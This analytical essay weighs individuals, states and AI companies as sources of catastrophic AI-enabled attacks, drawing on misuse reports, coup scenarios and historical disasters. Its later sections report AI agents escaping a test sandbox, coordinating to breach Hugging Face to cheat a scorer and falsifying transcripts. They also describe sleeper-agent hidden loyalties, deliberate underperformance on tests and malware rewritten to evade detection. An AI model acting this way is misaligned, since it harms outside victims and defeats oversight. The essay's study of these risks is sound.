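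The September report gives more detail about a Russian operation. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They also took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security products detected their malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to slow hackers down by detecting their tools, so a government that automates the rewriting can keep up an operation with fewer people.

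But the hackers wanted information, and criminals used AI in similar ways. Anthropic also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them used a single stolen login token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The company concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-backed operations from individual hackers. If so, states are losing part of their advantage in hacking, even as AI makes their hackers more productive.

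### Weapons work in China, Russia and Yemen

Anthropic found six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons or for related intelligence and procurement.

| Place | Use of Claude | What Anthropic could establish about the users |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A cell running three weapons programmes |
| China | Specification and proposal for a defence against torpedoes | Probably linked to a defence manufacturer |
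| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | A military researcher, linked to institutions including an army academy |
| China | Briefings on foreign microwave weapons | A self-described defence intelligence writer |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of armed drones | A small freelance team, not a state body |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau |

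The Yemeni cell went furthest towards a working weapon. It gave several copies of Claude separate roles, such as writing code and reviewing it. One of its projects was a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell test-fired a smaller guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, and the cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

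The Russian team designed its drones so that onboard software could select targets, including people, and trigger the explosive without a human decision. The team had trained the recognition system on footage from the war in Ukraine. Its members claimed to have money from the defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. In China, the researcher working on air defences changed his simulation's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

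These cases support the claim that AI multiplies expertise. In the four that involved developing weapons, the users already had experience and access to hardware, and Claude mostly replaced software engineers. The cases are weaker evidence about states, because one group was freelance and the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, is an armed organisation that few governments recognise. None of the six cases involved a weapon of mass destruction.

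### Five cases of biological research

The report's biological cases come closer to the danger Lentzos describes, but the purpose of the work is uncertain. All of the cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld the names of their countries and institutions.

In May 2026 Claude's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their locations. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other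 companies.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimated that these models gave mainly clerical help with analysis, study design and ideas.

In a third case, Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory on how viruses in the smallpox family suppress immune defences. The filters let the request through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two users designed or modified toxins within state-supported programmes, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins only vaguely in official progress reports.

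Scientists might do all of this work to develop vaccines and drugs. The researcher may have kept the progress reports vague to hide a weapon, or to stop rivals from copying a discovery. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. But the cases show that trained scientists with state support value these models enough to get around bans, and Lentzos's argument depends partly on this. Nobody outside those governments knows whether any of them wants a weapon.

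Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, is less worried about chatbots than about models built specifically for biological research. He thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, but that this may change as the specialised models improve, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. Those models would be most useful to people who can make and test what the models design, so his view fits well with Lentzos's.

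### What one company can see

The number of state-linked cases in Anthropic's report doesn't show what share of all misuse comes from states. Anthropic sees only its own users, and it searched harder for some kinds of users than for others. In biology, the company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would find state research no matter how many amateurs were misusing the model.

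Anthropic's geographic rules have a similar effect. The company doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so a scientist there breaks the rules by using it at all, while a scientist doing the same research in a country where Claude is available would be an ordinary customer. The report therefore contains much more about America's rivals than about America and its allies.

Other biases make states' use of AI harder to see. A government with its own models can ask them anything without a foreign company knowing. The Chinese researcher working on air defences ran a private model alongside Claude. In Mali, a consultant apparently working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million phone SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

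Even when Anthropic can read a conversation, it may not know who is typing. One account in the biological cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also warns that a sophisticated hacking operation is no longer evidence of a skilled hacker. It regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very skilled, so it is probably least likely to notice the most capable attackers.

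### Deterrence

Governments can expect retaliation. A government gains from an attack on average only if *G* is greater than *a* × *R*, where *G* is its gain from the attack, *a* is the probability that the victim identifies it, and *R* is its loss from retaliation. If that loss would be five times the gain, even a 20% chance of identification is enough to deter it. Individuals who expect to die anyway don't have to weigh this risk, which is the main reason to think that states are less likely to attack.

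History supports the theory of deterrence, but only for victims who could retaliate. Germany had large stocks of nerve agents in the Second World War but didn't use them on the battlefield, partly because its leaders believed the Allies had them too. Japan used biological weapons against China, Italy used gas against Ethiopia, and Iraq used it against Kurdish villagers, none of whom could respond in kind. Deterrence therefore protects powerful countries much better than weak ones or a government's own citizens. Even the prospect of retaliation didn't stop the armies of the First World War, which all soon had gas and kept using it for years.

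A government may also hope to avoid being identified, because an outbreak can look natural and a proxy can take the blame for an attack. But using proxies has not made recent attackers anonymous. The British prime minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for a suspected plot against the airbase at RAF Fairford soon after it came to light, LBC reported. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia within days, though Russia denied responsibility. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. That punishment was mild, but the attack was far smaller than a mass killing. A government considering a much larger attack would have to assume that its victim might retaliate on strong suspicion alone.

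Deterrence should be weakest when a government is about to fall, because its leaders have little left to lose. The evidence is mixed. Germany still had its nerve agents in 1945 but did not use them as the regime collapsed. Japanese officers planned that year to spread disease on the American west coast, but the army's chief of staff reportedly cancelled the plan. Two cases can't establish that desperate governments will always hold back, and in both, other people could have refused to carry out the attack or stopped it. If AI replaced some of those people, fewer subordinates could refuse a desperate leader's orders.

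### A safe first strike

Bostrom describes another way deterrence could fail. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a surprise attack can still retaliate, for example from submarines. If some new technology allowed a "safe first strike", Bostrom's term for an attack that destroys or disables the forces needed to retaliate, each side would have to fear that the other would strike first. He points out that fear alone could then drive a government to attack even if it would have preferred peace.

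A government that thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, causing damage *L*, has an expected loss of *q* × *L* if it waits. If it strikes first, it suffers *S*, the damage from whatever retaliation the rival can still manage. Striking first looks better when *q* is greater than *S* ÷ *L*. If retaliation would do 90% as much damage as a surprise attack, the government needs to be more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If retaliation would do only 5% as much, a probability just over 5% is enough. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other.

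AI might reduce *S* by helping to find hidden missiles or by breaking into military communications. Nobody has shown publicly that it can do either reliably against a major nuclear power, and a single missed submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities. The Chinese software in Anthropic's report does a conventional version of this task by ranking which of an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts to suppress first. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a safe first strike has the same reason to attack early as one that is right, so the danger exists even if AI works less well than governments think.

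This is probably the most serious argument for fearing states, because nuclear arsenals already exist and AI would only have to change the decision about whether to use them. It is also the hardest to test, because no country has ever been in this position against a large nuclear arsenal.

### Blowback and treaties

A contagious weapon can infect the country that released it. During the Second World War, Japanese troops in China entered areas that their army had contaminated, and by one account about 1,700 of them died. A government could try to vaccinate its people beforehand, but it would struggle to hide a mass vaccination, and the pathogen might mutate and make the vaccine ineffective. Modern travel makes it harder still to keep an epidemic in one country.

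The risk of infecting their own people gives most governments a strong reason to avoid contagious agents, but it has not stopped all of them from developing such weapons. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox for use against distant enemies, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in its programme who defected to the United States in 1992. Soviet planners were preparing for a total war, in which infection at home would have been one danger among many. The risk also does not deter governments from using agents that don't spread from person to person, although these would usually kill fewer people.

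The Biological Weapons Convention did not restrain the Soviet programme. The convention allows defensive research and has no inspectors, so a government can describe weapons work as defence, even to its own staff. Anthropic writes, in its discussion of research with unclear aims, that most of the thousands of researchers at Alibek's organisation, Biopreparat, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

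Treaties still help by forcing governments that cheat to work in secret, which is slow and expensive, and by giving scientists who discover the truth a reason to speak out. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme largely from defectors. AI could weaken that protection by reducing the number of scientists a programme needs, and therefore the number who might defect.

### Advantage rather than mass death

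Governments usually want something that mass death wouldn't give them, such as territory, secrets or a frightened opposition. Even when states use banned weapons, the target is often a single person. North Korean agents apparently had Kim Jong Un's half-brother killed with a nerve agent at an airport in Malaysia in 2017, and the Salisbury poisoning was also an assassination attempt. In the state-linked cases that Anthropic reported, the hackers wanted information and the weapons work was conventional. Most of the biological research the company found at state institutions was ordinary civilian science, though the purpose of some was unclear. Governments' aims are usually limited, which is a strong objection to the claim that a state is likely to carry out a catastrophic attack in peacetime.

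In war, a state may treat mass death as a means to victory or accept it as a side effect. War also makes it harder to decide what counts as a catastrophic attack using AI. If an AI-planned bombing campaign counts as one coordinated operation, a state is by far the most likely attacker, since hardly anyone else has an air force. But if the government would have bombed the same cities anyway and AI only sped up the planning, AI could have added little to the harm, even if the death toll was enormous.

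A weapons programme can also kill people without its government ordering an attack. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so only people and animals downwind died.

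Any estimate of the harm from states' weapons programmes should include accidental leaks like the one at Sverdlovsk, even though they aren't evidence that states are likely to attack anyone. Suppose that each laboratory working on a contagious agent had a 0.3% chance per year of a leak that started an epidemic. Ten laboratories would then have about a 59% chance of at least one such leak in 30 years. If AI led each of them to run twice as many experiments at the same risk per experiment, the chance would rise to about 84%.

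## The case that companies are the main danger

People who call AI companies the main danger may mean different things, because a company can do great harm without ordering an attack. Some think that a company's leaders will deliberately use AI to attack people or seize power. Others think that companies will carelessly supply the means to someone else, or that their AI agents will do serious harm nobody ordered. Only the leaders' deliberate acts count as misuse by the company. AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers, but nobody has shown that an AI company planned a mass killing or a coup.

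### Replacing the people who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a company's leaders might take over a country. They note that nobody can seize a country alone, because even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or warn others. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI did these people's jobs and obeyed one person, that protection would disappear.

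A plot that needs fewer people to obey has fewer chances to fail. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each of whom would obey with 80% probability. If they decided independently, the chance that all 20 obeyed would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI systems that never refuse replaced 15 of them, the chance would rise to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real officers' decisions aren't independent, because they watch one another. One refusal may end a plot, or early success may lead the rest to obey.

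Unlike a president or general, a chief executive has no soldiers to replace with AI. Forethought suggests that he could instead replace his engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy one and install it in its weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

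Those experiments don't show that a hidden loyalty would survive years of development. If auditors had a 30% chance of finding it in each of five generations, it would escape all five audits only 17% of the time. But the audits might not be independent, because a trick that worked once would probably work again and the auditors might be using AI with the same loyalty. Forethought therefore wants outside auditors to see the training data and code as well as the finished model.

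The company's leaders could also have far better AI than anyone else because they get new models months before the public, and they could insist on using them unmonitored. Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability. Forethought estimates that a company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI by 2030. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee. The leaders could also tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

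All this assumes AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can do physical work through robots. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that existing systems were nowhere near this, and that experts disagreed about when or whether it would arrive. Of these abilities, hacking has advanced fastest since then. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos already makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller group could disrupt important computer systems at a decisive moment. But disrupting a government's communications doesn't give anyone control of its troops, and hacking would do so only if the army had already replaced many of its soldiers with machines.

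### What a company's leaders might want

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, includes AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. He thinks misuse of AI to gain or hold power is probably a substantially greater worry than destruction by individuals and small groups. But he ranks companies fourth, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in ranking companies low, though he could have left them out altogether.

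Mass death would hurt a company's business, but its leaders may have goals other than profit. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a government AI project fears that Pentagon officials will turn his system into a weapon, so he makes it secretly loyal to himself. In another, a government tries to break up a company that has become too powerful, and the company's chief executive responds with an army of tiny drones. Neither leader sets out to kill large numbers of people, and both could tell themselves that they were acting in self-defence.

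The argument about individuals relied on billions of people, among whom even a very rare wish will occur somewhere. Very few people run AI companies, so the motive has to be fairly common to matter. Suppose 30 people have enough control over a leading AI system to attempt a coup:

| Share of people who would act on the motive | Chance that at least one of the 30 would |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.003% |
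| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 79% |

A wish for mass murder is probably rare enough to belong near the top of this table, but willingness to seize power may be much more common. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and suspects that many people would seize power only if they happened to be able to. That is a reason to deny people the opportunity, regardless of what we think of their character.

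We also know little about how well suited these people are to so much power. Amodei has said that there is "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the fastest-growing AI companies, and that he was uncomfortable with how power had become concentrated "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Unlike most generals, who have spent decades in an institution that teaches obedience to civilian government, a founder may have had no such training and may also control the company's board.

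### The need for a state's weapons

In the early nineteenth century the British East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. But it ruled its territories under a royal charter, and the British government took them over in 1858 after many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled. No AI company has a similar army or charter. Amodei says the main limit on AI companies is that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what they would need to do to build an AI dictatorship would be illegal or "exceedingly suspicious".

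Two of Forethought's routes would let a company use a state's weapons instead of its own, either by giving military AI a hidden loyalty or by hacking it. Both require the state to have already automated much of its force, but not all of it, because historically a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep the others from intervening. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers would make either route harder, unless they all relied on the same underlying model.

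Otherwise the company would have to build its own weapons. Forethought imagines a company that first becomes enormously rich, legally builds factories and general-purpose robots, and then quickly converts them to make drones. Automation would remove the workers who might alert the authorities. But factories that large are easy to see, even if their purpose is unclear, and the government of the country where they are built can cut off the electricity, arrest the executives or send in troops. The scenario works only if the government waits until the company has become stronger than the army. For now, a company would need a state's help, or at least its inaction, to take over a country.

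An executive would also have to trust his AI completely. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, a reader points out that someone using AI to seize power can't easily use other people to keep the AI under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power for itself. That risk should deter a cautious executive but may not deter one who is confident in his engineers.

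Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, and not to let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Such promises would make preparations for a coup easier to recognise, although someone planning a coup would have little reason to keep them.

### When a seizure of power is also an attack

A coup is a catastrophic attack only if it causes mass deaths or comparable damage, and many coups kill few people. If a company's drones killed 60 officials and guards during a coup, the death toll would exceed California's threshold of 50 but be far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

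It is clearer to count the deaths in the takeover itself and to treat the tyranny that follows as a separate harm. Permanent loss of self-government can reasonably be considered as bad as mass death, and Forethought warns that rulers who depended on nobody could commit atrocities and might stay in power indefinitely. But a lone killer can't govern a country, so counting lost freedom would make companies and governments look more dangerous relative to lone killers without any change in the facts.

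A gradual rise to power doesn't count as a single attack. Amodei worries that companies could use their products to "brainwash" tens or hundreds of millions of users, but even if that worked, it would be closer to propaganda than to an attack. A slow takeover could still include an attack. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly carries out a devastating cyberattack on essential services and blames a foreign power so that he can claim emergency powers. That cyberattack would count as a catastrophic attack if it killed enough people, whatever happened afterwards.

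### Supplying the means

A company can make an attack by others more likely by publishing a dangerous model's files, offering the model with weak safeguards, or storing the files so carelessly that someone steals them.

A company can also create danger by withholding a model. In 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* calls this a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but objects that a private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could defend themselves. Hospitals and foreign governments outside the programme had to wait for access.

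Measures that keep a model away from terrorists can concentrate power in the company that owns it. Forethought recommends sharing access to dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies, such as outside auditors, AI safety institutes and legislators from all major parties, and having them monitor how the company uses those abilities. This would make a coup less likely than if one company had sole access, and carry less risk from terrorists than public release. But each additional body with access is another place where someone could steal the model, so the case for sharing depends on how well those bodies protect it.

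If an attack follows, both the attacker and the supplier may be responsible. The attacker chose to kill, and the supplier's share of the responsibility depends on whether it could have foreseen the attack and prevented it at a reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand gave a version of this test in 1947: a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, so the company should pay for it.

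A company that cared only about money might still leave the safeguard out. If the company could pay at most $300 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save it only $30 million a year in expected compensation, which is less than the safeguard costs. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters. It also works badly when nobody can estimate *P*, as is usually the case with AI.

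Companies can also argue that an attacker would have found an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model and a rival releases an equally capable one six months later. The first company can say that it added only six months of danger, and the rival can say that it added none because such a model was already public. Both claims may be correct, yet attackers now have permanent access to a dangerous model. This is a good argument for rules that bind all the companies, but it does little to excuse any one of them.

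If a terrorist kills people with a model that a company released carelessly, a ranking of attackers should count those deaths only under the terrorist, since also counting them under the company would count them twice. But focusing on the company may still be the better way to prevent such deaths, because a government can inspect a handful of AI companies much more easily than it can find every would-be terrorist.

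### Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster shows that a company can kill thousands of people without meaning to. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The Indian government's count of the dead later rose to 5,295, which is more than the number killed on September 11, and other estimates exceed 15,000.

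The gas escaped after water entered a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. Several systems that should have prevented or limited the leak were out of service. The managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration, partly to save money, and the flare that should have burned off escaping gas was disconnected for repairs. Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison.

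Union Carbide maintained that a disgruntled worker had deliberately put the water into the tank. Indian investigators rejected this, and no court has convicted anyone of sabotage. But even if a worker did carry out the attack, the managers were still responsible for running a plant in which one angry man could kill thousands. An AI company would be in a similar position if its weak safeguards allowed a customer to kill thousands.

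Bhopal is weaker evidence about how likely such a disaster is with AI. The plant's managers knew that the gas was deadly and that thousands of people lived nearby, and once the reaction began, the gas could kill them without an attacker doing anything difficult. A chatbot has no such stock of poison, so someone who misuses one still has to carry out the attack.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents doing harm that nobody ordered happened during a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computer environment without internet access, but the agents found ways to reach the internet and communicate through a shared software store. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41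 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

Two employees of the evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to cheat. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They worked out the answers another way but believed that the scoring program would also check their method, so they attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the program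 worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check their method, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI made several mistakes before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. When agents overloaded the software store and caused an outage in July, the people handling it did not understand what the messages meant. They fixed some flaws and let the tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

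OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during these exercises. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Training had also contributed by rewarding some complicated forms of cheating. OpenAI had "trained" the model behind most of the attack "to be highly persistent and diligent", according to the company's report, as quoted by CyberScoop. It had then given the model exercises that were impossible to solve.

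This is strong evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI had little reason to invent failures that embarrassed it. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, did not check OpenAI's account of its detection failures and planned remedies, which they write were outside their remit. They also write that OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They took no payment. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

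Neither account suggests malice by the company. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI gained nothing from it. The breach exposed OpenAI's own secrets, delayed important research and forced the company to rebuild its defences. The agents' recorded reasoning also fits cheating better than a wish to do damage. Some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as permission.

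If a company ordered an attack, it could claim that its agents had acted without being told to. Investigators would need the agents' instructions and logs to disprove this, but the logs may be unreliable. The agents in July were looking for ways to fake their records to fool the scoring program, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked.

The breach is also evidence of what these models could do if someone ordered an attack. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and broke into a real company without human direction. A chief executive, a dishonest employee or a thief with the same models and enough computing power could direct them at a chosen target. OpenAI expects other models, including freely available ones, to have similar abilities soon, and warns that people may deliberately use them for such attacks. But the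 breach killed nobody, and breaking into a technology company like Hugging Face doesn't establish that the agents could have shut down a power grid or taken over an army's weapons.

Developers other than OpenAI have had similar failures. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

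It is harder to say how common such failures are, because the public mostly learns of them when a victim notices or a company admits them. Axios, summarising Amodei's warnings in January, wrote that AI companies have so much money and power at stake that their leaders will be tempted to play down risks and hide alarming test results. A developer that has disclosed no failures may have been more careful than OpenAI, or may not have looked for them.

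## Comparing the attackers, and those that fit no single class

Some attackers don't fit a single class, but people who argue that individuals, states or companies are the greatest danger all assume that attackers do. An employee can use a government's laboratory for a crime of his own, and a government can attack through a militia. A thief can take a weapon or an AI model that someone else spent years developing. Classifying such cases differently can change which attackers look most dangerous.

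### The anthrax letters

A week after 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to the newsreader Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to the Democratic senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators believe that at least one other letter reached a publishing company in Florida, where a photo editor became the first person to die. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught anthrax and five died, while about 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. Two of the dead worked at a Washington postal centre, which then closed for more than two years.

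The letters seemed to come from foreign enemies. All four recovered letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". On 15 October President George W. Bush pressed the FBI to look for Middle Eastern links, and three days later Senator John McCain connected the anthrax with Iraq, according to the blog emptywheel's *Anthrax Timeline* (2008). According to The American Conservative, by the end of the month ABC News was citing four sources who said that Army tests had found an additive in the spores. People associated that additive with Iraq's old weapons programme, but later tests did not find it.

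The Washington Post's *Anthrax from within* reported in October 2001 that senior FBI and CIA officials thought the sender of the anthrax was probably an extremist in the United States with no connection to al-Qaeda, although Bush and others had publicly said they suspected Osama bin Laden. One official said the only significant clue pointing to foreign terrorists came from FBI behavioural scientists, who believed, wrongly if the FBI's eventual conclusion is correct, that the writer had not learned English as a first language.

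Investigators took nearly a year to find the mailbox the sender had used, across the street from Princeton University. In August 2002 the public learned that investigators were interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland. They later cleared him. By 2007, genetic tests had led them to a flask of spores that the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins had created and looked after at the same laboratory.

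The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. Just before each posting he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a good reason for it. The anthrax vaccine programme he had devoted his career to was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. He also had a habit of posting parcels from distant towns under false names. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2010 the Department of Justice concluded that he had acted alone.

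The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found the genetic evidence weaker than the government had claimed and concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The spores were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory. The sender would also have had to grow new spores from the flask's contents, and the reviewers could not tell what skills this required or whether it took days or months. They wanted further study of inconsistent traces of the same strain from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax.

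A second review, *Anthrax* (2014) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results. It took no position on Ivins's guilt. One of the genetic tests had a false negative rate of 43%, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*, so it could wrongly clear a laboratory whose samples contained the mutation. PBS Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) describes a sample from one of Ivins's colleagues that tested positive for all five markers, while a duplicate from the same vial tested negative for all of them. The FBI replied that it had complete confidence in the results and had never relied on them alone. Nobody has published a comparable case against anyone else, so Ivins remains the most likely sender, but the evidence does not rule out another person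 with access to the strain.

If Ivins was guilty, the attacker was an individual who got his means from a state. That is worrying because an insider can use a government's equipment for his own purposes, and no threat against his government will deter him. But the case gives little reason to fear amateurs, since Ivins had over 20 years' experience. Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy, that the untrained gunman in Orlando killed about ten times as many people as the letters did. The sender may, however, have wanted to frighten people more than to kill them, since the letters to Brokaw and the *New York Post* told their readers to take penicillin.

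The mistaken suspicion may have done more harm than the anthrax. Bergen thinks the letters shaped Bush's understanding of the dangers America faced. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, about four years before genetic tests pointed to Ivins's flask. Bergen estimates that the invasion and the civil war killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. The letters were only one influence on the decision to invade, but if they raised the probability of war by even one percentage point, their expected indirect toll was about 2,000 civilians, compared with five direct deaths. An individual can therefore do damage on a state's scale if a state misjudges who attacked it.

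The attacks also led the United States to expand its biodefence research, which gave more people the kind of access that Ivins had. Preparing for biological attacks may reduce the harm a foreign enemy could do while increasing the number of insiders who could carry out an attack.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let a program spread from one computer to another without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

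On 12 May hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Within hours a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a way to halt it, but it still reached over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of health service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

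NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software and combined EternalBlue with other ways of spreading. It also demanded money, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread beyond Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even companies in Russia. The American government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

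Neither attack used AI, and nobody has confirmed a death from either. Both count as state attacks if we classify attacks by who launched them and accept the Western governments' attribution. That is evidence for fearing states, as is the fact that a state made the tool. But criminals also used the leaked tool, for example to secretly generate cryptocurrency on strangers' computers. The NSA could not recall EternalBlue, and anyone who judged the danger from the agency only by its own operations would have missed the harm that followed the leak.

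The usual remedy for a leaked hacking tool is to repair the flaw it exploits. EternalBlue, for example, no longer works on computers with Microsoft's patch installed. If an AI model that could find new flaws leaked, repairing any one flaw would not make the model useless, because attackers could use it to find more flaws for new tools to exploit.

### Militias with a state behind them

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. A Dutch court later convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in absentia for helping to bring a Russian missile system to an area held by Russian-backed separatists. The separatists could never have built such a missile themselves. The court thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Russia denies any involvement.

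International courts disagree about when a state is responsible for what its proxies do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations concerned. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control" of the group. The looser test assigns many more attacks to states, so a ranking of attackers could change depending on which test is used.

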